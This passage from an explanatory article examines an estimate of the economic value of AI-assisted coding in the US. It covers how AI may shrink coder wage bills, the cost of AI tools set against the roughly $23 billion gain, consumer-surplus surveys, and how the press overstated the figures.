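The lower end moves by $1 billion or $2 billion and the upper end by $13 billion to $26 billion. These figures come from a simplified version of the adjustment that uses invented responses to price. The paper cites two studies of how demand for patents and trademarks responds to price. Its own adjustment may use those responses because no estimate was available for code, and it is unclear how well they apply.

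The wage bill itself can also change. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) found that growth in the number of US coders slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release, though the number kept rising. They concluded that a slowdown in the industries that employ coders did not explain this. If AI lets an employer get the same code from fewer people, the benefit is a smaller wage bill, not extra code. Multiplying that smaller bill by the gain in commits would then miss part of what AI is worth.

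### What do the AI tools cost?

The $23 billion estimate is 3.6% of $637 billion. It is the value of the extra code before subtracting the cost of AI tools, such as subscriptions.

The total cost of the AI tools was probably small in 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who put the US revenue of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google from generative AI in 2024 at about $7 billion. That figure covers all uses, but subtracting all of it from the benefit of the extra code would still leave $16 billion to $31 billion. The cost would matter much more if the gains were limited to Python, because the total benefit would then be $4 billion to $6 billion.

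Heavy use of agents has since raised costs. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that AI tools cost $100 to $250 per developer per month with moderate use and $500 to $2,000 with heavy use of agents. If a developer's coding costs the employer $100,000 a year, a 3.6% gain is worth $300 a month. That would cover moderate use but not heavy use of agents, though heavy users presumably gain more than 3.6%.

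The same paper counts the time developers spend writing instructions for AI, checking its suggestions and repairing its mistakes. Subtracting all of this time from the GitHub estimate would count some of it twice. A developer who spends an hour checking AI code has one less hour to make commits. The 3.6% already reflects that hour, but not the time a colleague spends reviewing the code or someone else spends repairing it a year later.

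Economists can also ask users directly what AI is worth to them. Collis and Brynjolfsson, with Felix Eggers, estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024, meaning the value to users beyond what they paid. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates that this surplus rose from $116 billion in 2025 to $172 billion in 2026, based on how much money people would want in exchange for giving up the tools. These surveys cover all uses of AI, not just coding, and a few enthusiasts have a large influence on the results. In 2026, the average amount people wanted was $124.50, while the median was only $11.40.

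### How the press reported the value

Tech Defused's *America tops vibe coding ranks* reported the first version's upper estimate as "$14.4 billion worth of AI-generated code". That estimate covers only the extra output, not everything AI wrote. If AI writes 29% of all code and that code is as valuable as handwritten code, it accounts for about $185 billion to $308 billion of the published wage bill. Most of it replaced handwritten code, so the extra value is much smaller. Masiero's *AI in software dev*, a report for the German technology site Heise, gave the published range correctly and warned that it generalises from Python.

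Daniotti et al. call their figures "back-of-the-envelope calculations", but in the press release the Complexity Science Hub says the US economy gains "at least $23 billion" a year. That figure is the lower end of the main estimate, and it holds only if AI raises output as much in private code and other languages as it does in public Python code. In the release, Neffke calls the estimate likely conservative. This is fair if measurement error is the largest problem, but less so if busy periods explain much of the gain or the extra commits are worth less than average.

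The article's conclusion is also stronger than its calculations support. It says the value is most likely "at least tens of billions of USD", but its estimate is $4 billion to $6 billion if the gains are limited to Python.
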